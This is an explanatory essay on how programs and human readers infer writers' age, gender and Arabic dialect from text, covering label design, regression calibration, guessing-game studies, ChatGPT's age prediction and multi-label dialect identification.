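Their labels mixed two senses of age. They usually had no date of birth for the blogs and Twitter accounts, so annotators used the year the person started a degree. Anyone who started after 2006 was labelled 18–24. A woman who began a degree at 40 in 2007 would be given that label at about 47, and a program that correctly recognised a writer in her forties would be marked wrong. Such people may be rare, but the youngest group contained only 10 of the 78 English-language bloggers in the final test, so one or two would affect the results.

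### Age as a number

A program can avoid bins by predicting the age itself, a method called regression. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé wrote in 2011 that, as far as they knew, they were the first to publish results for this from text. Their model has the form

estimated age = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each x is the frequency of one feature, such as a word or a pair of word classes, relative to the length of the text. Each β is a weight the program learns, which raises or lowers the estimate in proportion to that frequency. β₀ is the estimate for a text with none of the features.

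They trained the model on the blogs, transcripts of telephone conversations, and the breast cancer forum together. Each feature had one weight shared by all three collections and a separate weight for each collection. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true age, then the average error in years for the full model and for the shared weights alone.

| Texts | Correlation | Average error, full model | Average error, shared weights only |
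|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 0.70 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.74 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| Breast cancer forum | 0.54 | 6.5 | 17.5 |

The correlation of 0.74 means that the model accounted for 55% of the variation in the telephone speakers' ages. The blogs have the smallest average error, but most of the bloggers were young, so large errors were less likely. If ages were evenly spread within each group, guessing 23 for every blogger would be off by about 6.9 years on average. The model's average error was roughly two-fifths smaller than that.

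The last column shows how much the estimates depend on the people in the training data. On the forum, the shared weights still ranked people by age fairly well (a correlation of 0.46), but the estimates were off by 17.5 years. The main reason is the starting value, which was 22 for a model trained only on the blogs and 46 for one trained only on the forum. A program moved to a new website can therefore get everyone's age badly wrong even if it still ranks them correctly from youngest to oldest.

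The weights also show which sense of age the model had learned. Words about school lowered the estimate, and so did "student" on the telephone. "Granddaughter" raised it, as did "retired" on the telephone and "wife", "husband" and words about jobs in the blogs. These words are evidence of social age, which the model converts into years as if people reached each stage of life at the usual age. "Kids" had a positive weight specific to the blogs and a negative one specific to the forum, probably because having children at home distinguishes a blogger from the many teenagers there and a forum member from women whose children have grown up.

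If so, the model should underestimate the age of a 45-year-old student and overestimate that of a 38-year-old grandmother. These would be systematic errors of the kind the critique predicts. But some of the strongest weights had nothing to do with life events. "Like" and "just" lowered the age estimate, and "well" raised it in telephone conversations. Age grading or generational change could explain these weights.

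In *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013) compared predictions of age group, life stage and exact age for Dutch Twitter users. Their program did better than people at all three tasks, though both had trouble with older users. When the researchers put a version online in May 2013, the University of Twente's *Computer guesses age and gender of tweeters* reported an average error of less than four years.

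The program predicted age less accurately when the public used it than in earlier tests. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder (2014), in *TweetGenie*, found an average error of 6.1 years for 135 users for whom someone had entered a correct age on the website, and 6.2 years for another 50 accounts drawn at random from those that visitors had entered. They attributed the larger error to the large number of older users, whose ages the program had always predicted less accurately.

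In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this difficulty to social age. Teenagers are under the most pressure from their friends to depart from adult conventions, while adults use more standard language to be taken seriously and get on at work. Someone's writing therefore changes more between 15 and 20 than between 40 and 45. This is a problem for a linear model, in which a given change in word use adds the same number of years to the predicted age whether the writer is 15 or 60.

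### Life stages

If language mostly follows social age, a program could predict social age directly, with classes such as school pupil, student, employee and pensioner. A person's label would then change with their stage of life. The program would group a 45-year-old student with other students, whereas one that predicts age in years would get her age wrong.

But life stages are also categories, and people can be in more than one at once. A student who works three evenings a week and has a child is a student, a worker and a parent, but a dataset with one label per person can record only one of these. Life stages also have no single order, since people can retire and then enrol at a university, so a researcher cannot easily measure how far off a wrong answer is. Everyone has exactly one date of birth, although it is often missing from the data too.

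The Twitter study recorded both age and life stage for its users. Researchers could use such data to test whether errors in predicted age fall mainly on people who reached a life stage unusually early or late. If so, the errors come from assuming that everyone reaches each stage at about the same age. If the errors are just as common among people who reached it at the usual age, they have another cause, such as the program having too little text.

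### The legal threshold of 18

Some purposes require chronological age, divided into just two categories. In most countries, people legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday. A final-year school class may include 17- and 18-year-olds who share lessons and friends and spend their evenings in much the same way. A program that relies on what they write and do has almost no evidence to distinguish them, yet the law requires it to classify them differently. The two categories are correct here, and a better description of the pupils' social age would not help.

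Whoever runs such a program can still choose which errors it makes. Suppose its estimates are normally distributed around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. If the cut-off is an estimate of 18, the program will accept as adults 43% of people aged 17 and a half and 12% of those aged 14 and a half. Raising the cut-off to 21 reduces these figures to 12% and under 2%, but the program will then treat 57% of people aged 20 and a half as minors.

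ChatGPT makes this kind of prediction about its users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that a model would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. ChatGPT reduces the exposure of users it places in that group to material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies these restrictions by default, which amounts to raising the cut-off in the example above.

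The model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. Only the topics come from the content of conversations. An adult might be placed under the restrictions because her account is new, or because she is a teacher who spends her afternoons on homework questions. A 17-year-old who has left school and works night shifts might be classified as an adult. Neither error need involve language, but hours and topics, like words, are evidence of how someone lives.

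OpenAI does not give an error rate in either description. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which covers the same report, describes this as the rate "at times" and gives a figure of about 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, the system would class about 12 million minors as adults.

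The 12% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of adults the system classed as minors and how old the misclassified minors were. The first figure matters because a program that restricted everybody would never mistake a minor for an adult. As for the second, if nearly all the misclassified minors were 17, most of the errors would come from how close they were to adulthood, but if many were 13, the system would be missing people whose lives differ greatly from an adult's.

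OpenAI's age prediction can change as the account is used, and can move someone from the adult version to the restricted one even if that person gave a date of birth on signing up. Adults can correct a mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. The document establishes chronological age by giving a date of birth, while a selfie can only show how old someone looks, which is closer to biological age. A 19-year-old with a young face may therefore need the document.

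Once a user has verified her age, OpenAI stops making predictions about the account. A permanent label is right for an adult, since she will not become a minor again. But verification mostly corrects the error of classifying adults as minors. An adult with a restricted account has a reason to prove her age, while a minor misclassified as an adult has little reason to report the mistake.

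## What readers guess from tweets, compared with the recorded label

If people convey gender and age by how they write, readers should notice, and their impressions may differ from the labels in a dataset. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, compared the two using an online game in which players read a stranger's tweets and guessed the author's gender and age. They concluded that treating gender and age as fixed biological variables is too simplistic. Some of their results support that conclusion, but others would be expected even if the fixed labels were adequate.

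### The Dutch guessing game

The researchers had a collection of over 3,000 Dutch Twitter users, whose gender and age annotators had recorded from tweets, profiles, and pages on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. For the game, the researchers picked 200 of these users at random, 102 female and 98 male. Six in ten were under 20. The researchers chose between 20 and 40 tweets by each user, replaced the names and removed the links. Everyone who drew a particular user saw the same tweets. After each guess, the player saw the recorded answer, the computer's guess and other players' guesses.

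Between May and August 2013, players made 46,903 guesses. The researchers discarded implausible ages and most repeat visits, which left 41,989, or about 210 for each Twitter user. The majority guess of a user's gender matched the label for 168 of the 200 users, an accuracy of 84%.

| Recorded label | Most players guessed male | Most players guessed female |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 82 | 16 |
| Female | 16 | 86 |

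Players who made at least seven guesses were right 71% of the time on average. A classifier that used word counts scored 69%.

Most players and the classifier were both wrong about 21 users, or 10.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only about ten users. A 16-year-old boy wrote "lalaloveya" and used hearts, and 77% of the 181 players who saw his tweets took him for a girl. His account showed that he mostly talked with female friends, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs.

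Another example is a 40-year-old woman who joked that she had fallen flat on her face and so had the Dutch cabinet. Only 46% of 200 players guessed that she was female, so she also counts as an error, but a split that close to even could easily be chance. Her tweets gave readers little evidence of her gender, whereas the boy's misled them. The 16% of users whom the majority got wrong includes both kinds of case. We would need to know how many of those 32 users were near ties to tell how many really came across as the other gender.

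The share of players who guessed "male" varied widely from one user to the next, and the men's range overlapped with the women's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a binary label were reasonable, the users would have formed two distinct groups, but the spread shows how much the tweets reveal and is compatible with two categories or with many. Everyone either owns a dog or doesn't, but if players had guessed which, the share of "yes" guesses would have varied just as widely, because some owners tweet about their dog every day and others never mention it.

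The players' guesses do show that the label "male" or "female" leaves out something readers notice. A classifier trained on binary labels can recover part of it. Its score, which expresses how strongly it leans toward one gender, had a correlation of 0.58 with the share of players who guessed "male".

### Would more tweets help?

With 210 guesses per user, the quirks of individual readers mostly cancel out, but the quirks of the tweets remain because everyone read the same ones. If a woman's 20 tweets came mainly from the week of a football tournament, nearly all her readers might guess that she was a man, and so might the classifier.

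To find out how often this happened, a researcher could show new readers 20, 100 and then 500 tweets by each person. With more tweets, readers would make fewer errors caused by too little text, but they would still misjudge people who usually write like the other gender. If the error rate fell from 16% to 3%, too little text would explain most of the errors. If it levelled off at 14%, most of the misjudged users would be people whose style does not fit their label. A smaller test would be to draw a second set of tweets by the 32 misjudged users and see whether new readers made the same mistakes.

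Nobody ran these tests on the game's users, but results from classifiers suggest what they might show. Burghoorn, de Boer and Raaijmakers (2020), in *Gender Prediction Using Limited Twitter Data*, trained a Dutch language model to predict the gender of 720 Twitter users. Its F1 score, which is close to accuracy when there are about as many women as men, was 0.72 with 20 tweets per person, 0.74 with 50, 0.82 with 100 and 0.83 with 200. Errors therefore fell by about two-fifths between 20 and 200 tweets, and almost all of that drop came by 100 tweets. If the players' errors fell by the same proportion, the 16% would become about 10%.

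That is only a rough guide, because the scores varied a good deal between rounds of testing and the model belongs to a family that normally reads at most 512 word fragments, so it may not have made full use of the longest texts. Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well TweetGenie, the public program behind the game, identified gender, using the same two samples as for its age estimates. With 200 tweets per person, it was right for 82% of the 50 random accounts and 94% of the other 135 users. Both figures are better than the 69% in the game, but the first sample is so small that the true figure could be from about 69% to 90%, and the users in the second were not typical of Dutch Twitter.

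A larger English-language study, *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, points to a similar level of lasting error. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) paid nine people in the United States to guess the gender of each of 2,607 users from Burger and colleagues' dataset. Each reader saw 20 tweets from a pool of 100. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time, and majority votes were right 85.8% of the time. A classifier that used all 100 tweets scored 82.9%.

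The majority and the classifier disagreed about 13.6% of the users. Since there were only two possible answers, exactly one of them was wrong in each case. Their overall error rates were 14.2% and 17.1%, so both must have been wrong about roughly 9% of users, compared with 2.4% if their errors had been unrelated. The classifier was wrong about those users even with 100 tweets.

This is close to the 10.5% in the Dutch game. Even with several hundred tweets per person, Bamman and colleagues' classifier misclassified about 12% of people. Probably about one Twitter user in ten writes in a way that leads both people and simple programs to guess the wrong gender, and the rest of the 16% probably comes from having too little text. A better program might classify some of that tenth correctly, since word counts miss much of what a text contains.

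### What a guess measures

"Perceived identity" is the gender or age that readers attribute to a writer. Nguyen and colleagues use it to measure how strongly people emphasise their gender in their tweets. But the guesses came from a game that asked players for the correct answer and scored them against a computer. A player who believed that most people who tweet hearts are girls had good reason to guess "girl", whatever personal impression the tweets made. The guesses are therefore predictions of the recorded label, and they depend on what the players believed about women and men.

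The label is also less biological than the paper's term "biological sex" suggests, because annotators worked from names, photographs and profiles, which are all ways people present themselves. The study therefore compares how people come across in a whole profile with how they come across in a few anonymised tweets.

Readers' own characteristics affect what they guess. Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, in *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts*, asked readers to place Twitter users in one of five age groups. Readers aged 18 to 22 recognised 8% of the users over 40, while readers over 40 recognised 27%. When unsure, readers tended to guess closer to their own age. The youngest and oldest readers were the most confident and the least accurate. When guessing gender, women were right 75% of the time and men 73%.

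In the 2016 study by Flekova and colleagues, readers more often mistook men for women, while the classifier more often mistook women for men. The readers' majority guess was wrong for 16.5% of men and 11.7% of women, and the classifier was wrong for 14.6% of men and 19.6% of women. The researchers then trained one classifier on the readers' guesses and another on the genders users had stated, and tested both on other users. The one trained on guesses was only slightly less accurate overall (83.4% against 85.3%), but it mistook 21% of men for women, compared with 15% for the other. A model trained on annotators' judgments can therefore learn their systematic errors.

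Flekova and colleagues explain readers' errors by saying that people use mostly accurate stereotypes but exaggerate them. For example, using words such as "players" and "teams" had a correlation of 0.37 with being taken for a man and 0.28 with being a man. However, a reader who gave every clue exactly the right weight would show a similar gap without exaggerating, because guesses depend entirely on the tweets, and the tweets reveal gender only imperfectly.

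If readers weight a clue correctly, its correlation with real gender should equal its correlation with their guesses multiplied by the correlation between the guesses and real gender. The majority vote implies that the guesses correlate with real gender at about 0.72. For sport, this gives 0.37 × 0.72 = 0.27, which is almost the same as the real figure, so readers seem to have weighted sport about right.

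Golf is a better example of a stereotype that misled people. A group of words about golf and motor racing had a correlation of 0.28 with guessed age. Correct weighting would imply a correlation of about 0.18 with real age, but the actual figure was 0.09. This result still calls for some caution because the group ranked first among the 1,000 compared, and the most extreme result in a long list is usually partly due to chance.

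A program can also identify gender more accurately than readers do. In the earlier study by Burger and colleagues, the majority of five paid readers identified gender correctly for 65.7% of users, while the classifier scored 75.5% on the same tweets. About a third of those users wrote mainly in languages other than English, which may have put many readers at a disadvantage.

### Why older users seem younger

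In the Dutch game, the average of all guesses for a user was off by 4.8 years. Individual players who had made at least seven guesses were off by 5.8 years, and a linear regression program by 6.1. Players tended to overestimate the age of the youngest users. They guessed too low for users in their late twenties and older, and the error grew with the user's age.

Nguyen and colleagues point to the pressure on adults to use standard language at work, and cite sociolinguistic research showing that this pressure peaks between the ages of 30 and 55. If people in mid-career write alike, readers cannot tell a 35-year-old from a 50-year-old.

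However, older people would seem younger than they are even without any pressure at work. A predictor is calibrated if the people it judges to be 40 are 40 on average. Suppose some tweets could come from a 60-year-old or from any of the far more numerous 35-year-olds who write the same way. Guessing 60 would usually be much too high. A calibrated predictor therefore guesses an age in between, which underestimates the 60-year-old's age.

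The size of this effect depends on the correlation r between estimated and true age. In a calibrated predictor, the errors are unrelated to the estimates, so the covariance between estimates and true ages equals the variance of the estimates. It follows that r is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the true ages. The slope of the line that relates estimates to true ages is the covariance divided by the variance of true age, which equals r²:

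estimated age ≈ average age + r² × (true age − average age)

The regression program in the game had a correlation of 0.81. The average age of the 200 users was probably about 25, given how many were teenagers. A calibrated program would then put a 60-year-old at 25 + 0.81² × 35, or about 48, an underestimate of 12 years that is unrelated to careers.

The average of the players' guesses was pulled more strongly toward the middle, even though it correlated more closely with true age (0.87). The paper also reports a correlation of −0.87 between the players' errors and true age, and together the two correlations imply a slope of about 0.49. The table shows the effect, again assuming an average of 25 for both true and guessed ages.

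| True age | Calibrated program (r = 0.81) | Calibrated crowd (r = 0.87) | Crowd's actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 | 18 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 35 | 36 | 32 |
| 60 | 48 | 51 | 42 |

The explanation about work could account for the nine-year difference between the last two columns at age 60, but so could averaging the guesses. Each player allows for uncertainty by guessing close to a typical age. Averaging 210 guesses cancels individual errors, which raises the correlation, but it does not remove the caution that all players share. The slope for the crowd should then be the square of the correlation for a single player. A correlation of 0.70 would give 0.49, which is the observed slope. Nguyen and colleagues do not report that correlation, but the difference between the players' average error and the crowd's suggests that it was close to 0.7.

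The English-language data provide a check on this. Single guesses of age correlated with true age at 0.42, and the average of nine guesses correlated at 0.63. The slope for the averaged guesses should be about 0.17 if individual caution explains the pull, whereas it would be about 0.40 if the crowd as a whole were calibrated.

Programs that estimate age from photographs show the same pattern, though conventions about writing at work cannot explain their errors. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that estimates were too high for young people and too low for older ones in every dataset it tested, and that the errors changed direction between the ages of about 30 and 40. In a collection of celebrity photographs, estimates averaged 5.8 years too high for people under 20 and 8.8 years too low for people of 60 or over.

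The two explanations are compatible. If people in mid-career do write alike, their tweets contain less information about age, and a sensible guesser will stay closer to the average. Players in the game disagreed more about the ages of older users, with a correlation of 0.69 between a user's age and the spread of the guesses. This fits the explanation about work better than a uniform pull toward the average. But some of that difference would appear in any case, because players are very unlikely to guess ten years too low for a 14-year-old.

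A game with equal numbers of users at every age from 15 to 75 would directly test whether players' guesses are pulled toward the average age, provided the players knew about the even spread. If so, players should overestimate the ages of 35-year-olds and begin to underestimate at about 45. If they still guessed too low for people in their thirties, the pull toward the average could not be the reason.

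Researchers could test whether people in mid-career write alike by showing readers tweets from two people and asking which person is older. Readers could not play it safe by guessing an age in the middle. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, readers should find it much harder to order a 40-year-old and a 50-year-old than a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old. Pairs that include a retired person should be easier again, since research that Nguyen and colleagues cite finds that people return to less standard language after leaving work. The 200 users included too few retired people to check this.

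In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models a similar task. They had to match three exam answers to authors aged 17, 28 and 45, using each age once. DeepSeek V4 assigned the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 3 of 36. Since the models had to use every age, a tendency to guess near the average age cannot explain DeepSeek's errors, which must come from how it read the texts. Lee chose these answers because the youngest author wrote the most formally, so the error rates do not show how often models misjudge teenagers in general.

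## Dialects that overlap, and texts that belong to several at once

A dialect label usually describes a text rather than a person, and a text can belong to several dialects at once. A tweet's author has only one date of birth, but the tweet itself can be ordinary Syrian, Jordanian and Yemeni Arabic. Researchers have still mostly given each text a single dialect label, and native speakers have now checked how well this works for Arabic.

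### Borders on a continuum

A dialect continuum is a chain of neighbouring varieties in which each differs slightly from the next, but the differences add up, so people at opposite ends may not understand each other. Suppose 20 villages lie along a road. Of the words for 100 common things, two change between each village and the next, and no word changes more than once. The first and last villages then differ in 38 words. A border halfway along the road puts villages 10 and 11 in different dialects, though they differ in two words, and villages 1 and 10 in the same dialect, though they differ in 18.

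Dialects change more abruptly in some places than in others. Dialectologists call the line on a map where one feature gives way to another an isogloss. The model in *Spatial evolution of human dialects* (2017) suggests that isoglosses run close together in some places because indentations in a coastline collect them and cities push them away. A traveller who crosses many isoglosses within a few miles will notice a border, while in other regions the change is gradual. Wilbert Heeringa and John Nerbonne found that geographical distance explains most differences in pronunciation, though some neighbouring places differ more than their distance would predict. hellog (2013), a Japanese blog on the history of English, quotes their conclusion that dialects form "a continuum with varying slope" or one with "unsharp borders".

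A border can mark a real change in speech, but how big the change must be to count as a border is a convention. Politics also influences where people draw borders. Chambers and Trudgill point out in *Dialectology* that people treat Norwegian, Swedish and Danish as separate languages for reasons that are as much political and cultural as linguistic.

Dialect labels would have two other problems even if every border between dialects were sharp. The first is that dialects overlap: an ocean separates British from American English, but "See you tomorrow" belongs to both. The second is that people mix dialect with the standard language, as when someone begins a comment in standard Arabic and ends it in Egyptian. Such a comment may sound natural only to Egyptians, and so belong to only one dialect, even though half of it is in standard Arabic.

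A dataset can handle overlap by storing several labels per text, and mixing by storing a score for how much dialect each text contains. Where the borders between dialects are gradual, researchers can do without categories. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) places Italian dialects on a geographic continuum when it evaluates language technology, instead of comparing dialect categories.

Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *DialUp!*, trained translation programs without dialect labels, using standard text altered to imitate how related varieties differ. They substituted similar sounds and changed word endings. For six Romance varieties that one program had translated badly, the average score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 9.6 to 21.1. Random changes to letters and words added only 0.6 points, so the improvement came from imitating real patterns of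 variation.

### How location became a dialect label

Arabic has more than 420 million speakers and presents all three problems. Schools teach Modern Standard Arabic, which people use in official documents and the news. In daily life they speak local dialects, which have no standard spelling but now appear widely on social media. Researchers often group the dialects by region, using five regions: the Maghreb (north-west Africa), the Nile Basin, the Levant, the Gulf, and the Gulf of Aden. They also group them by country, with more than 20 countries, and by city, with more than 100 cities. Arabic dialect identification is the task of automatically assigning a text to one of these groups.

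Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, describe four main ways of labelling texts for this task:

- Annotators choose a dialect. They tend to claim sentences for their own dialect, and few people know all the others well.
- Speakers translate the same sentences into their own dialects. The labels are correct, but translators can arrive at identical wording. In one collection, "Where is the station?" has the same translation in the dialects of 12 countries.
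- Researchers search for words that they consider typical of one dialect. This finds only texts that contain those words.
- Researchers use the writer's location or nationality.

Labelling dialect by location takes little effort, and it works for countries where annotators are hard to find. Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *NADI 2020*, the first Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification contest, with tweets from 21 countries and 100 provinces. They collected tweets from people who had stayed in the same province for ten months and labelled each tweet with that province.

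This method assumes that people come from the place where they tweet, that they write in its dialect, and that each tweet contains something that distinguishes that dialect from others. An Egyptian who tweets from Kuwait violates the first assumption, and anyone who tweets in standard Arabic violates the second.

*NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024) checked location labels against the judgments of native speakers. The researchers collected 75 dialect tweets from each of 14 countries and recruited three speakers from each of nine of those countries. Egyptians accepted 71 of the 75 tweets from Egypt as possible Egyptian Arabic, but Tunisians accepted only 37 of the 75 from Tunisia. Across the nine countries, local speakers accepted 500 of 675 tweets, or 74%. Some of the rejected tweets may be in local dialects that the three speakers did not know, but rejecting about a quarter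 of the tweets is a lot when researchers had used the labels as the correct answers.

Programs can also match location labels without learning anything about dialect. In the data for the 2021 contest, 52 of the 66 tweets that mentioned Lebanon came from Lebanon. A program that learns to label every tweet containing the country's name as Lebanese would be right about most of those tweets, but it would mislabel an Egyptian's tweet about a holiday in Lebanon.

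### Sentences that several regions share

*Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) measured overlap by adding three speakers from Jordan and three from Saudi Arabia to the same data, for a total of 33 people from 11 countries. Everyone judged whether a speaker of one of their country's dialects could have written each tweet. The researchers counted a tweet as valid in a country if at least two of its three speakers accepted it, and in a region if it was valid in at least one country there. They dropped 72 tweets that were valid in none of the 11 countries, which left 978.

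Of these, 544 (56%) were valid in more than one region and 116 (12%) in all five. Only 249 (about 25%) were valid in just one country. Regional labels therefore reduce the overlap but do not remove it.

The Maghreb was the most distinct region, with 62 sentences valid in all the others but not there. Only 11 sentences were valid solely in the Gulf of Aden, a region represented by Yemen alone, and Keleg and colleagues question whether it should count as a separate dialect region.

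The size of the overlap depends partly on how the question was worded. A speaker who says that a compatriot could have written a tweet may mean only that nothing in it sounds foreign. If the researchers had asked whether people would write it that way themselves, they would probably have found less overlap. On the other hand, including speakers from more countries could only have increased the number of countries where each sentence is valid. Speakers from the same country also disagreed fairly often, so different judges might have classified borderline sentences differently.

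Some researchers have tried to avoid ambiguous sentences by searching for words that supposedly belong to one dialect. Keleg and colleagues tested two sets of these word lists. Words on one list of Egyptian terms appeared in 60 of the 978 sentences, but only 36 of those sentences were valid in Egypt, and only 21 were valid only there. One reason is that different words can share a spelling. An Egyptian word for "someone" is spelled the same as a standard word for "limit", which appeared in a sentence about Tunisia's chances against big teams. That sentence was valid in Tunisia and Algeria but not in Egypt.

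Other lists did better. Words from a Levantine list appeared in 38 sentences, 34 of which were valid in the Levant and in no other region. But those 34 were only about 5% of the sentences valid in the Levant. A carefully chosen list can find text that is almost certainly Levantine, but it misses nearly everything else Levantine speakers might write.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Overlap limits how well a program can score when each sentence has only one recorded label. Suppose a sentence is valid in n dialects and the dataset records one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. A program that names any valid dialect will match the label with probability 1/n. For the question about the station, where the label is one of 12 countries, that probability is about 8%.

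Keleg and Magdy average this over a whole dataset. If p₁ is the share of sentences valid in one dialect, p₂ the share valid in two, and so on up to N dialects, the expected accuracy of a program that always gives a valid answer is

highest expected accuracy = p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + … + p_N/N

If 60% of sentences are valid in one dialect and 40% in two, the ceiling is 60 + 20 = 80%.

In the 2025 data, 434 sentences were valid in one region, 428 in two to four, and 116 in all five. The ceiling would be (434 + 214 + 23) / 978, or about 69%, if all 428 were valid in exactly two regions, and about 58% if all were valid in four. The paper's histogram gives the actual distribution in rounded percentages.

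| Regions where the sentence is valid | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 44% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Valid answers that match the label | 44.0% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 63.1% |
| Valid answers counted as errors | 0% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 36.9% |

A program that never names a wrong region would therefore score about 63%. Every one of its recorded errors would be a correct answer.

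Less accurate programs are affected too. A program that named a valid region for 80% of sentences, regardless of how many regions each sentence was valid in, would score about 50%. About three-fifths of its recorded errors would actually be valid answers.

Keleg and Magdy found something similar when they examined a real program's errors. They trained it to choose among 18 countries and tested it on tweets each labelled with one country, where it scored 50.7%. Speakers of seven dialects then looked at 490 sentences that the program had assigned to their dialect but the dataset had assigned to another. The speakers accepted 325 of these (66%) as their dialect. Counting those 325 as correct raises the program's share of right answers from 60% to 86% of the 1,215 sentences it had assigned to the seven dialects.

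That share may be somewhat too high. Each dialect had only one judge, who saw only sentences the program had already assigned to it. If these judges claimed sentences for their own dialect as readily as other annotators do, some of the 325 were real errors.

The ceiling also assumes that every valid dialect is equally likely to be the recorded one. If 70% of the sentences valid in both the Levant and Yemen came from the Levant, a program could match 70% of those labels by always answering "Levant". Place names in the tweets would help it further. A program that scored well above 63% on these tweets would probably have learned where tweets tend to come from, as well as which dialects they fit. Invalid labels lower the ceiling, because a program that gives only valid answers can never match them.

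The maximum achievable accuracy differs between datasets. Keleg and colleagues list earlier region-level results that range from about 51% to 94% accuracy. The highest comes from sentences that people translated into the dialects of five cities. The translators may have added local features to make their dialect stand out, which would leave less overlap than in ordinary tweets.

Whether the missing 37 points should count as correct answers depends on what the program is for. They should if its purpose is to identify which dialects a text fits. But if it is meant to identify where the writer lives, only one answer is right, and a tweet that is valid in all five regions does not reveal it. The program's wrong guesses are then real errors caused by a lack of evidence, like readers' wrong guesses about the gender of authors whose tweets give few clues to it. A single label suits that purpose,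 but it records the writer's location, not the dialect of the text.

### How far a sentence is from the standard

Giving a text several labels can record that dialects overlap, but it does not show how much dialect a mixed text contains. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) introduced a measure of this, the Arabic Level of Dialectness, which is a score from 0 to 1 for how far a sentence departs from standard Arabic. Researchers who study African American English use a related measure, dialect density, which counts features of the dialect.

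The score can distinguish between sentences that a simple count of dialect words would treat as equal. An Egyptian can write "the man cheered us" in standard Arabic, or make it slightly Egyptian by changing the word order and one letter of "man". Replacing the verb with an everyday one that Levantine speakers also use makes the sentence more dialectal, and a more strongly Egyptian verb makes it more dialectal still. These last two versions contain the same number of dialect words.

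The researchers calculated the scores from older ratings of nearly 128,000 newspaper comments and article sentences. At least three people had rated each text as standard (0), a little dialectal (1/3), mixed (2/3) or mostly dialectal (1), and its score is the average of their ratings. This average can hide disagreement, as with one comment that switched between standard and Egyptian Arabic. Its score of 0.56 is closest to mixed, but two people had rated it a little dialectal and the third mostly dialectal. Keleg and colleagues suggest that people can read the standard part with an Egyptian pronunciation, which makes the whole comment sound Egyptian.

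The score also helps to predict overlap, and does so better than sentence length. In the 2025 data, many sentences of 16 to 25 words were valid in several countries, although researchers had often assumed that only short sentences are ambiguous, since a longer one has more chances to include a local word. The number of countries where a sentence was valid had a correlation of −0.28 with its length and −0.52 with its level of dialectness. Squaring these correlations shows that length accounts for about 8% of the variation in how sentences rank by number of valid countries, and dialectness for about 27%.

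The same people judged both dialectness and validity, so their personal habits could have created part of this link. But when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of a program trained on the newspaper ratings, the correlation was still −0.45, so most of the link seems to be real.

A score for distance from standard Arabic is far from perfect, partly because a word can be very different from the standard and still be common almost everywhere. Shaban and Habash (2025), in *The Arabic Generality Score*, give the examples of "shway" (a little) and "mafi" (there isn't), which are widespread in the Levant, the Gulf and North Africa. They propose a second score for how widely a word is used across dialects. With both scores, a program could tell a widely shared dialect word from a local one even when the two are equally far from the standard.

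A score from 0 to 1, like a category, depends on who gives it. Keleg and colleagues compared how speakers of different dialects rated sentences that were valid for both groups. Moroccans rated the sentences they shared with Saudis 0.29 lower on average than Saudis did, almost a whole step on the four-step scale. Each country had only three raters, so the gap could reflect those individuals rather than their dialects. The researchers therefore also compared whole regions. Speakers from the Maghreb gave ratings 0.13 lower than speakers from the Levant, and 0.14 lower than those from the Gulf and Yemen combined. When the researchers reshuffled the raters into random groups 50,000 times, gaps this large almost never appeared.

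These figures leave out every sentence that only people in the Maghreb would accept, so they do not show that the dialects there are closer to standard Arabic. A possible explanation for the figures is that people rate a word as more dialectal if they use it in daily life, even when it is also standard. For example, standard Arabic has two forms of a word for wine. Egyptians use one in conversation and know the other from the Quran, so they may think of the first as dialect.

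In the 2024 and 2025 data, a sentence's average score comes only from speakers of the dialects in which it is valid, so different people rate different sentences. Adding Moroccan raters would tend to lower a sentence's average even though its words had not changed. Researchers can correct for this if the dataset stores each rating with the rater's dialect instead of only the average.

### Training and testing with several labels

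In 2024, the organisers of the Arabic contest stopped asking for one dialect per sentence and asked instead for every country in which the sentence was valid. This is multi-label classification, in which an item can have several correct labels. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are valid) with recall (the share of valid answers that it finds). They calculated F1 for each country and averaged the results.

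A program that named only its most likely country was correct about 77% of the time but found just 18% of the valid answers, for an F1 score of 27. Answering yes or no at random for each country scored 37, and the best of the three teams scored 51.

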